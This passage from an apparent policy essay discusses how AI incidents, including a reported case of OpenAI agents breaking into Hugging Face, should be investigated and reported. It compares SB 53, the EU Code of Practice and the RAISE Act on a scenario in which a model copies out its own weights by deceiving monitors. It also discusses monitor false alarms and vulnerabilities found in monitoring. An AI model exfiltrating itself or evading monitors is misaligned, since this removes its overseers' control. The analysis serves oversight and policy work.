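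In a letter of 9 September, Sen. Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had restricted the information available to METR and Redwood Research, and gave the company until 24 September to answer. It also asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation. The commentators Arnold and Llerena objected that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the attack had needed OpenAI's consent. According to Common Dreams, they want a federal body that can compel companies to produce documents and testimony.

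Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes and can subpoena witnesses and evidence under the U.S. Code. Airlines must preserve the wreckage and flight recordings. An AI board with similar powers would have been especially useful in July, because it could have demanded records from both OpenAI and Hugging Face. Neither company could identify the cause from its own evidence, and METR had access only to OpenAI's.

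Compulsory powers have drawbacks. A company that expects a subpoena may volunteer less. Accident boards also often take a year or more to report, whereas METR published its findings just over six weeks after the attack ended. American air-safety law reduces the first problem by barring the use of the board's reports in lawsuits for damages. A similar rule for AI incidents would give companies less reason to prefer to blame a human, although prosecutors and regulators could still bring cases using other evidence. Congress could combine the two approaches by creating a board that hires researchers such as METR's, as Arnold and Llerena suggest.

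### Reporting before anyone knows the cause

A company may have to report an incident to the authorities before it knows who was responsible. California's SB 53, a law on the safety of the most advanced models, took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it requires developers to report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

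- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or removal, that results in death or bodily injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, broadly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

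The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires developers who sign it to send the EU's AI Office a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The code explicitly includes the exfiltration of weights, whether by a person or by the model itself. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

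These rules treat the possible explanations of the example case differently:

| What really happened | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer or a foreign service took the weights, and nobody was hurt | No report required on these facts | 5 days |
| The model copied out its own weights by deceiving the company's monitors, and nobody was hurt | 15 days, if this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk | 5 days |
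| The escaped copy then shut down a power grid and people died | 15 days, or 24 hours if more lives were in imminent danger | 2 days |

Under the California law, a company that blames the engineer may conclude that it has nothing to report. If it learns a month later that the model was responsible, the copy could have been running for that month without the authorities knowing. The European code avoids this problem for stolen weights by using one category for exfiltration by people and by models. But its deadlines start when the developer learns that its model was involved, so a misreading can still delay a report on an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which ended on 13 July, a week before OpenAI first saw evidence of its models' involvement.

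New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, sets a shorter reporting limit of 72 hours. Amendments she agreed with legislators set a starting date of 1 January 2027 and brought the Act's definitions close to California's, so it shares the weakness of tying the duty to report partly to the incident's cause.

A company can work to the shortest disclosure deadline that would apply under any explanation it still considers plausible. Its first report would state the facts, such as the volume of data, the token and the destination, and list the possible causes without choosing one. Lee says the post-mortem does not resolve when disclosure deadlines should start.

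### What the precautions cost

Frequent false alarms could make these precautions very expensive. Suppose a company's monitors send out 20 severe alerts a week, all of them false, and staff clear 16 within half an hour. The other four each stop a coding agent for a day, at the $200,000 a day assumed in the earlier calculation. The yearly cost is

4 × 52 × 200,000 = $41.6 million,

which is not far below the $50 million loss that a pause was meant to prevent. If staff could clear those four alerts in two hours each, the cost would fall to about $3.5 million. The company would therefore gain a great deal from having people on duty who understand the model and can find its records quickly. Too many false alarms would also teach staff to ignore them.

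Better monitors would help, but their reliability is uncertain. OpenAI says its current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, although OpenAI had already studied that attack. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

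Researchers also lose time when nothing is wrong. OpenAI has accepted slower research in exchange for tighter control of its evaluations, according to SecureWorld. A competitor that takes fewer precautions may gain an advantage, which is a reason for legislators to set minimum requirements for everyone. Practice can reduce the delays. Bloch advises boards to ask whether their companies have rehearsed an attack by an autonomous AI. A useful exercise would give the team the 02:10 alert without revealing whether the culprit in the scenario is the engineer, a spy or the model.

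Keeping the model on the list of suspects also makes it easier for a dishonest engineer to blame the model. That excuse is less useful if the company has already secured the run records, because a thief who told the agent to make the transfer would probably have left the instruction in them. The thief also wouldn't keep any access during the delay, since the token stopped working in the first hour.

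But the thief would have more time to hide or sell a copy that had already left the company. If the evidence suggests this is happening, the company may have to go to the police before the review date, while telling them that the model is still a suspect.
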